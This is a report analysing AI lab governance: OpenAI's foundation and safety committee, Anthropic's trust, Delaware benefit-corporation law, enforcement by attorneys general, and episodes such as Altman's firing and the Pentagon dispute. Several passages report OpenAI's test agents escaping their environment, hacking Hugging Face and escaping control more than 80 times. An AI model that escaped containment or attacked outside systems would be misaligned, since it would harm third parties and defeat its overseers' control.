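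Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that many other releases had slipped because it asked for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but Kolter did not give enough detail to show which models were late, for how long or at what cost. OpenAI may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because they cost little.

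What the committee can do depends on what it knows. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive everything the directors regularly get, plus any other safety information given to the board. But this information comes from managers, who may not know about a problem themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company took about a week to realize its own models were responsible. The models were undergoing an internal evaluation, so there was no release for the committee to approve. The committee's remit also covers model development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee is now overseeing the investigation.

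Its members are also part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The group pointed out that this description omits the foundation's oversight role, which the attorneys general had worked hardest to keep.

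Christiano's arrival should help because it gives the committee a second member who can question OpenAI's technical claims. Christiano led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and has tested advanced models for the US government. Christiano is keeping the government job but in that role will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That deals with one conflict of interest, but it also means the government loses an experienced evaluator for every company's models.

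OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and in September 2026 it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also set out no safeguards for models at the highest risk level, "critical", even though OpenAI had by then put its Astra model at that level for hacking. OpenAI had promised an update in August. Until the framework sets standards for these safeguards, the committee has to judge ones that the company devises case by case.

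### If the foundation's stake fell to 15%

A listing alone would probably not reduce the foundation's stake to 15%. To dilute the stake that far from 22%, OpenAI would have to issue new shares equal to about 32% of the enlarged company. Anthropic's new shares, including those it sold privately to business partners, came to about 8%. The foundation's stake would more likely fall to 15% through several rounds of fundraising, or if the foundation sold some of its shares to pay for grants.

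| Power of the foundation | Effect of a fall from 22% to 15% | Who would have to agree to change the power |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | None | The foundation, after 21 days' notice to California |
| Veto a merger or a change of mission | None | The foundation, after notice for any material cut in its Class N rights |
| Keep profit out of safety decisions | None | The foundation |
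| Halt a release | None | The foundation and, for the contract, the company; California gets notice |
| Help protect directors from removal by investors | Weaker | Nobody, because the loss is automatic |
| Vote as an ordinary shareholder | Falls by about a third | Nobody, because the loss is automatic |

The only important loss is protection against investors who want to remove directors. If the foundation's stake fell to 15%, they would need about 78% of the other shares instead of 85%. If all the dilution came from new shares, Microsoft's stake would fall to just under 16%, and the foundation and Microsoft together could no longer block a two-thirds vote, as they easily can today. Investors could still remove no more than a third of the board each year, and the foundation would still name the successors.

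The other powers depend on documents rather than the size of the stake, and companies usually rewrite their charters when they list. For example, banks or large investors might ask OpenAI to define safety and security issues narrowly, or to make it easier for shareholders to remove directors. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, so investors cannot yet check what it proposes.

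The company could not make these changes alone. Amending a Delaware charter normally requires approval by the board and a vote of the shareholders. OpenAI would also need the foundation's written consent if the amendment affected the mission clause, which includes the safety rule, or harmed the rights of Class N. The foundation may even have to consent to the listing itself. It must approve new shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B shares issued in acquisitions. That exception suggests the rule could otherwise cover Class B shares, including any that OpenAI sold to the public for cash.

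These two layers of approval involve mostly the same people. Nine directors would propose the change as the company's board and then vote on it as members of the foundation's board. If Kolter and Christiano both objected, they would lose 9 to 2. Under the memorandum, the foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N stock altogether.

So the attorneys general are the only outsiders with a formal role in such a change. The memorandum stays in force after a listing, and OpenAI cannot end it without California's written agreement. To give up a power that the memorandum guarantees, the foundation would have to persuade the state or risk a lawsuit.

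### Overlapping boards, legal control

Critics doubt that the foundation is independent enough to use these powers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said that the two boards were virtually identical and that the foundation's directors, who include Altman, largely defer to him. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a nonprofit coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether the OpenAI foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Vélez and Vince also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

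OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, since two separate boards could spend months fighting over ordinary business, and directors who sit on both know the company much better than outsiders would. But a body that can overrule the company is partly meant to fragment governance, and the argument does not explain why so few directors serve the foundation alone.

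The foundation's wealth creates a second problem. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it owned $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock at the end of 2025 and a further $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The rights are presumably its warrant, which entitles it to more stock if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of the value of these holdings, but has said it will spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026.

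The OpenAI Foundation has a respectable motive for wanting OpenAI's shares to rise, because it wants to use the money to cure diseases. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed. Dilution would do little to weaken the motive, since even a 15% stake would be worth about $188 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. The committee must ignore shareholders' financial interests when it judges a model, but its members sit on a board that also has grants to pay for.

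Most of this is hard to check from outside. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. She also said that with the boards overlapping, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what safeguards would keep the foundation independent (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

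The defence starts with the law. OpenAI (2025) replied to critics in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, saying it was complying fully with its legal obligations and would continue to. No investor can appoint a director or outvote the foundation on the mission, and the rule against weighing profit applies to directors whatever their other loyalties. The foundation's directors also have a legal duty to the mission and the public, and an attorney general could take them to court if they ignored it.

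The states have given themselves ways to monitor OpenAI. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. Bracy reported in July 2026 that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, though its subject is not public. Not For Private Gain still describes the restructuring as a loss for the public, but it called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan and suggested that the states might end up supervising OpenAI more closely than before.

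The defence is right that the rules hardly limit the foundation's legal authority to stop a dangerous release, but the critics have the better argument about whether it will use that authority. The rules leave the decision mostly to people who also have to make the company succeed, and state officials who meet managers four times a year are unlikely to learn about a bad release before it happens. Kolter's two formal delays are some evidence against the most cynical view. Adding directors like Kolter and Christiano, and giving them their own staff, would address the critics' concerns better than any new clause.

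### Who picks the mission body, and who can remove it

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI foundation's directors both choose their own successors. Anthropic's trust is better separated from the business it oversees, because no Anthropic executive is a trustee and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, sits on the foundation's board and can help choose its next members, and nearly all the foundation's wealth is in the company's stock. But Anthropic's trust is much weaker, since it cannot choose a majority of directors without outside approval and has no stated power to halt a release.

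The two companies differ more on removal. Founders and employees together can probably override Anthropic's trustees, at least on the seat that decides the majority. Among OpenAI's insiders and investors, only the foundation's directors can dismiss a fellow director, so an outsider who wanted to remove one would have to go to court.

Fried and Reiter, who compared the two companies before Anthropic's listing, also see that as a danger. Apart from OpenAI, the only company they know of whose investors had no way to remove such guardians is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors announced that they would not renew the license of its Israeli seller. Its owner, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the seller what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and failed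 to stop the sales. One earlier case is weak evidence, and a foundation that investors could dismiss would do little to protect safety when it became expensive. But if the foundation's directors chose badly, OpenAI's investors could not correct them by voting.

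## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation choose directors, but the law determines what those directors must do and who can sue them. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which lets their directors spend heavily on safety but rarely requires it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors weigh safety against profit. Two state attorneys general also supervise OpenAI's foundation, but nobody in government has the same role at Anthropic.

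### The duty to balance

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (Title 8, sections 361 to 368). They require directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit, but don't specify how much weight to give each.

Suppose Anthropic's directors had to decide whether to delay a strong new model for more safety work. They could justify a delay by citing the company's stated purpose, or a release by arguing that it would benefit customers and bring in revenue for safety research. Either decision would probably satisfy the statute, provided the directors had considered the matter properly.

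Section 365 makes this protection explicit. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That last test rules out very few decisions. A board might fail it by releasing a model that its own testers agreed would help almost anyone build a biological weapon, but would probably pass if it accepted a disputed risk to keep up with a competitor.

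The requirement to be informed matters more in practice. Directors who never asked for a safety assessment, or ignored the one they received, would be in a weak position in court. Boards therefore have a good legal reason to commission tests and record their discussions, though they remain free to decide either way afterward.

Directors can own a lot of their company's stock and still be disinterested. Each Anthropic founder owns roughly 240 million Class A shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Under section 365, owning those shares does not by itself give Dario or Daniela Amodei a conflict of interest when they vote on a release, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. A stake in a business on the other side of a contract is a more serious problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, describes a $20 billion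 contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. If they voted on it, they would have trouble arguing that they were disinterested.

Directors who fail to balance competing interests as the law requires will usually pay no damages. A Delaware company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders who won such a case could still ask a judge to block or reverse the decision.

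OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, so its wording matters. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the company for dropping explicit references to safety from the mission. Delaware partly dealt with this problem in advance. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the company must carry out its mission using the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 document that discusses safety at length.

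### What an ordinary company's directors may do

An ordinary corporation's board can spend money on safety too. Courts seldom second-guess business decisions, so directors can delay a product if they have a plausible commercial reason, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers' trust. PBC status matters more when directors want to protect something they can't connect to shareholders' returns.

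In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down craigslist's "poison pill," a measure that would have penalized eBay for buying more shares in the classified advertising site. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist and ran it largely as a community service. They adopted the pill and other defensive measures after eBay, which owned about 28% of the company, started a competing site. They said they wanted to preserve craigslist's culture after their deaths. The judge reasoned that directors of a for-profit company could not use the pill to defend a policy that openly rejected increasing the company's value for shareholders.

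But the judge didn't order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements. Newmark and Buckmaster could keep charging for only a few because they held most of the votes. The case therefore limits what directors can do to a minority shareholder in the name of a mission, but is much less relevant to ordinary spending.

The law is stricter when a company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors had favored one buyer over another partly to protect people who held the company's debt. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that once a sale or breakup had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. This duty underlies Stavros Gadinis's example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk.

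Directors of a PBC have a good argument that they may accept a lower bid from a more responsible buyer, because the duty to balance has no exception for sales. Delaware's courts have had few chances to decide how much discretion this gives directors. A board that accepted a slightly lower price in exchange for firm safety commitments would have a much stronger legal defense than one that rejected an offer twice as high because it disliked the bidder.

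In both cases, PBC status would have helped directors who wanted to put another goal ahead of shareholders' financial returns, but it does much less to restrain directors who want to put those returns first.

### Who can sue, with the numbers

Section 367 sets a minimum stake for shareholders who sue over the duty to balance. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must own either 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. The minimum applies whether they sue in their own name or on the company's behalf, according to Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), a guide for lawyers.

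Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Two percent of the company would be about 361 million shares, worth $30 billion. At the offering price, $2 million of stock would be about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 750,000.

| Company | Value of 2% | Smallest stake that can sue |
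|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in May 2026, valued at $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at its offering price | $30 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI while private, valued at $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| OpenAI if it listed at the same value | $25 billion | $2 million |

A hundred people who each hold $20,000 of Anthropic stock could now sue together. Before the listing, only a few very large investors could have sued, and they had little reason to object if Anthropic put too much weight on profit. In this one respect the listing helps people who want to enforce the mission, but it gives the same right to shareholders who think the company spends too much on safety.

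Neither group would find it easy to win. Most such suits would be derivative, meaning that shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs must have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so an outsider cannot buy shares after a dangerous release to challenge it. They must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that too many directors are compromised for the board to judge that request fairly.

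If they got past that stage, they would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or had done something no sensible person would approve. The company would hold much of the evidence, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of records that shareholders can demand. Lawyers who bring shareholder cases usually take their fees from the money they recover, so they have little incentive to take a case that is unlikely to recover any.

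Anthropic's trustees could remove a director who disregarded the mission, but on the statute's wording they could not sue over the failure to balance unless they joined other shareholders who met the threshold. The trust's single Class T share, which Ortutay reported the trustees cannot sell, is far below 2% of the company or $2 million of stock. The OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies, since it holds about 22% of OpenAI Group by the estimate above.

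Members of the public cannot bring this kind of suit. Section 365 expressly provides that directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A person injured by an AI system may be able to sue for negligence or under product liability law, but not on the grounds that the board gave too little weight to humanity's interests.

The public may at least learn something from the reports that a PBC must send its shareholders. Section 366 requires one at least every two years, covering the objectives the board set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress and the company's own assessment of how well it did. The board sets the objectives and judges the results, and the statute doesn't require an outside audit. The report has to go only to shareholders, but a listed company with thousands of them could hardly keep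 it secret. If a board set a specific target and missed it, that would be useful evidence in court, which unfortunately gives boards a reason to set vague targets.

### How a company stops being a benefit corporation

A PBC can give up its status by amending its charter. Until 2020, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve such a change. The old section 363, Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), set the same threshold for an ordinary company that wanted to become a PBC. Delaware then removed both requirements, and the usual rule for charter amendments now applies. The board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. A company's charter can set a higher threshold.

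If Anthropic required only Delaware's minimum vote, the founders' estimated 57% of the general vote would be enough to approve a change. Under the old rule, they would also have needed a little over a fifth of the other Class A votes. The board would still have to approve the proposal, and the founders' three directors would need a fourth vote, probably from the designated director. Ortutay reported that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee, which can resist the trustees over that seat.

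If the company gave up PBC status, the trust would still elect directors. But those directors would then have the same duties as directors of an ordinary company, and would have to justify expensive safety measures as good for shareholders in the long run. At OpenAI, the foundation could veto changes to the mission clause.

Benefit corporation status gives a mission little protection when the people in control no longer want it, as happened at Musk's AI company, xAI. The company started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the law, and had dropped the status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI had no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so nobody with a separate duty to the mission had to agree to the change. Most outsiders learned of it only in August 2025.

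### Attorneys general at OpenAI, private holders at Anthropic

A public official can enforce OpenAI's mission because a nonprofit controls the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore sue over the mission on behalf of people who cannot. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

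California can also go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which decides any disputes under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). If a transaction requires 21 days' notice, the state can hire experts to examine it, and the foundation must pay their reasonable costs. That matters because an attorney general's office is unlikely to have many people who can value a trillion-dollar AI company.

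The agreement also has weaknesses. It sets no penalty for breaking a promise, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. Because the parties are the state and the foundation, California would ordinarily have to act against the foundation and rely on the foundation's control of the company. An attorney general can also decide not to sue, perhaps because other cases seem more urgent or because the state does not want to drive away a large employer. The first item in the memorandum is OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California.

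Anthropic's trust agreement leaves enforcement to private parties, namely the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders, because the trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. Morley and colleagues described the trust in 2023 as a "purpose trust", which Delaware allows people to set up for a goal rather than for particular beneficiaries.

These people are a poor check on trustees who become too lenient. The founders run the company and would have little reason to sue the trustees for failing to restrain them. Large investors might sue trustees who put safety too far ahead of returns, but few would spend money to make trustees stricter. The trustees could presumably go to court if Anthropic broke its agreements with them, for example by withholding information it had to provide. If the trustees did nothing, no official would have a clear duty to step in.

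In theory, OpenAI's mission is therefore easier to enforce. Whether that makes OpenAI safer depends on how much the attorneys general find out and what they are willing to do about it.

### What California's lawsuit claims

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. Bonta says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

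OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

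The suit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on the conditions of the 2025 restructuring, and Bonta's introduction to the complaint does not mention those conditions. California could bring similar claims against an AI company without a foundation, safety committee or public mission.

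Bonta had practical reasons to choose these laws. The state can seek $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and orders to change how OpenAI operates. Penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $5 billion if the judge counted each of a million misled users. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

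The complaint also raises doubts about how much the state learns from its regular contact with OpenAI. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations". Bonta now says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office. If Bonta's account is right, quarterly meetings with managers haven't removed the need for subpoenas, and the subpoenas have produced little useful information.

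If California wins, OpenAI may become safer because of laws that apply to any business, not because its mission bound it in the sense used here. The case could still produce evidence about the mission, since the foundation is a defendant and the state can ask what its safety committee knew about the earlier escapes and what the committee did about them.

Other governments are using consumer protection law similarly. Florida, which had no part in approving the restructuring, had already sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). *OpenAI Report Card* reports that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards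 from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's private trust does not protect it from this kind of enforcement.

### When a safety statement misleads investors

Investors can also sue a company for misleading them about safety, even if they own less than $2 million of its stock. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to sue under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

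If Anthropic's registration statement had described a safety test that never took place, and the discovery had pushed the stock 10% below its offering price, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering would have lost up to about $9.4 billion. Anthropic could reduce the damages it owed by showing that something else had caused part of the fall. Even so, lawyers would have far more reason to take this case than one about how directors balanced interests.

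Securities law punishes companies for deceiving investors, but it doesn't stop them from taking dangerous risks that they have disclosed. If Anthropic told investors that a model carried serious risks and then released it anyway, they would have little basis for a securities claim. Courts also tend to dismiss claims about general statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Precise promises are more likely to create liability, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to make fewer of them. The public would then have fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

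Investors might also sue a company for being more careful than they expected. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing played down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic later gave up billions of dollars to hold back a model, shareholders could argue that it had not properly warned them. Anthropic would answer that it disclosed its public purpose and the trust's power over the board on the cover of its filing. That answer is strong, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had told investors plainly how much money it was prepared to lose.

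OpenAI will have to make the same choice before it lists. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings in connection with the offering, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The company will also have to decide how fully to describe the 80 or more times it lost control of its agents. If it leaves out something important, buyers of its shares will be able to sue.

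## Judging past conflicts between safety and money

Anthropic and OpenAI have both turned down money or slowed their work, citing safety or principle. Both have also loosened a safeguard or gone ahead when caution would have been expensive. Executives made most of these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence about those executives than about Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

### Four criteria

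A past decision is strong evidence that the mission binds if it meets all four of these criteria:

- The choice cost the company real money.
- The company was free to choose otherwise.
- The mission body caused the choice or made it possible.
- An ordinary company in the same position would have chosen differently.

A conflict between safety and money tests a company's mission only if the cost is large for that company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $183 million a day, so $200 million is now roughly 26 hours of its revenue. Delays can also look more expensive than they are. If a model that would earn $1 billion a month is released a month late, and two-thirds of the customers wait for it while the rest spend their money elsewhere, the company loses about $333 million rather than the full $1 billion.

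A company that withdraws a product under a court order is doing what the law would require of any company. Many real cases are less clear, because executives may hold a model back when they expect regulators to step in anyway.

The mission body's role in a decision is usually the hardest to establish, because trustees and directors meet in private. They can cause a decision directly, by ordering a delay or replacing a director, or make it possible by protecting a cautious chief executive from investors who want a bolder one. Such protection leaves few traces, but there should at least be some sign that investors wanted the opposite decision and lacked the votes to get it.

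Comparing a lab with an ordinary company guards against crediting the lab's mission for decisions that any sensible company would make. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes even though no trust elects their directors, because lawsuits and a bad reputation would cost them more than the recall. For an AI lab, the best comparison is a rival such as Google or Meta, which sells similar products without a trust or foundation overseeing it.

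These criteria require evidence that outsiders can check. Christiano (2026) similarly wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI and every other AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Christiano also thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

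### Weighing one event with numbers

Few events meet all four criteria, but an event that meets two or three can still justify a small change in belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the size of that change. It requires a starting belief and estimates of how likely the event was if the mission constrains the lab and if it does not.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that a company's mission binds it, and the company then delays a profitable model. They think a delay was 60% likely if the mission binds and 30% likely if it doesn't. Out of 100 such companies, 50 would have a binding mission, and 30 of those would delay the model. Of the other 50, 15 would delay it. So 30 of the 45 companies that delay have a binding mission, and the person's confidence should rise from 50% to 67%.

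Only the ratio of the two estimates matters. Here it is two to one, so even odds become two to one. A second delay with the same ratio would raise them to four to one, or 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two delays that the same chief executive ordered in the same month for the same reason should count as little more than one delay.

When an event doesn't happen, that is also evidence. If the company had released the model on schedule, the relevant estimates would be 40% and 70%, and the belief would fall from 50% to about 36%.

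Companies tend to announce their sacrifices and keep quiet about the ones they decided against, which makes the probabilities harder to estimate. Outsiders will hear of some sacrifices whether or not the mission constrains the company. Suppose the chance of seeing an announced sacrifice is 60% if the mission constrains the company and 50% if it doesn't. Seeing one then raises a 50% belief that the mission constrains the company to only about 55%. Testimony under oath and documents from a lawsuit deserve more weight than a blog post, because the company did not choose which facts to include.

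### When a mission body never acts

Nobody outside Anthropic has pointed to a case in which its trustees publicly overruled management. This could be a bad sign, but strong trustees might also never need to do so. Executives who expect the trustees to object to a reckless release may never propose one, just as a company with a good auditor may have few accounting scandals. There may also have been no serious conflict yet, or the trustees may have settled one privately.

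The same silence would follow if the trustees always deferred to the founders, or never learned about the decisions they should have questioned. As a small example, the trustees left a board seat vacant for about five months in 2026, and outsiders could not tell whether the trustees were searching carefully, waiting for the listing or neglecting the job.

Suppose that a strong mission body has a 70% chance of going a year without intervening publicly, and a weak one has a 90% chance. One quiet year should then lower a 50% belief that the body is strong only to about 44%. Three quiet years would lower it to 32%, if the years were independent. A longer silence is therefore stronger evidence of weakness, and the evidence is strongest when outsiders know that an expensive conflict took place and that the body had the power to settle it.

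Internal records could show whether a safety committee deters risky releases or simply approves whatever it is given. An email in which a manager postponed a release because "the committee will never approve this" would be strong evidence that the committee has influence, even if it had never voted against anything. At OpenAI, the closest evidence of this kind so far is Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay.

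### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and no investor had a board seat. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details then or over the following days.

Many of OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The company was arranging for investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. Altman's firing put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Money was surely not their only reason, since many admired Altman and the board had hardly tried to persuade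 them. But the sale gave even employees with no strong opinion about Altman a reason to sign.

Microsoft made the threat believable by offering jobs to Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and any employee who wanted to follow them. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board, and it heard about the decision to fire Altman only shortly before the public did. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had rights to use much of its technology. The directors could legally have refused, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

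OpenAI says the dispute was not about safety. Stokel-Walker reported that an independent review found a breakdown in trust had prompted the board to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for OpenAI, which published only a summary of the findings. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, emphasized safety in 2024, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible, because a board that thinks its chief executive misleads it about safety has lost trust in the executive and also cannot oversee safety.

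The firing itself meets more of the criteria than most later cases. The directors could have kept Altman, they put a great deal of money at risk by firing him, and the nonprofit structure let them act without investors' permission. But if the review is right, they did not risk that money for the sake of safety, and boards of ordinary companies also fire chief executives they distrust.

The reversal is the more important part of the episode. Suppose the directors had a 20% chance of having to back down within a week if the nonprofit's control was effective, and a 60% chance if it existed mainly on paper. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that the control was effective would then be 25% confident after the reversal. These estimates are rough, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the reversal a good sign for the mission.

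How much this applies to OpenAI today is debatable. The Safety and Security Committee can now halt a single release without dismissing anyone, and employees are much less likely to revolt over a month's delay than over the loss of a popular chief executive. But OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion is over 14 times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, so employees who kept their stock have more to lose from a serious fight.

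### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Negotiations over how the military could use Claude later broke down, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

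In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and declare the company a "supply chain risk" unless it gave in. The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Dario Amodei refused, and Hegseth carried out the threat.

Anthropic then sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on the other law. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply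 chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

The refusal clearly cost Anthropic money, but the total is uncertain. The contract was worth at most $200 million, which mattered much more to Anthropic in February than it would now. The designation could cost far more, because it also affects contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work. If customers who account for 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue left because of it, the company would lose about $1.3 billion a year. The dispute may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits who admired its position, which would offset part of the loss.

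Critics of the decision, most obviously the Pentagon, see it as a private company trying to control how an elected government defends the country. Judge Gregory Katsas made this argument more specifically in the majority opinion, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security work the contract allowed. Anthropic argued that the limits covered two especially dangerous uses of its technology. Someone can agree with the Pentagon about who should set such limits and still accept that insisting on them hurt Anthropic.

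Anthropic could have agreed, and the government was pushing it hard to do so. An ordinary company would probably have found wording that kept the contract. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown and said the agreement included similar limits. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's mission body influenced the decision either.

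Anthropic's trust played no visible part in this case. Amodei refused and defended the refusal in public, and there is no good evidence that the trustees had to persuade him or protect him from investors who wanted to accept. They may have supported him privately, and knowing that investors did not control the board may have made the decision easier. But with a chief executive this firm, the refusal was nearly as likely without the trust as with it. If the chance of a refusal was 45% with a binding mission and 40% without one, the refusal raises a 50% belief that the mission is binding to only 53%.

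This may seem unfair to Anthropic, which kept its promise at considerable expense. The refusal should raise people's opinion of Amodei by much more than three percentage points. But the trust exists partly in case Amodei or a successor wants to do the opposite.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for deciding which safeguards a more capable model needs. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. This was potentially the most expensive promise the company had made, since it applied even if competitors carried on.

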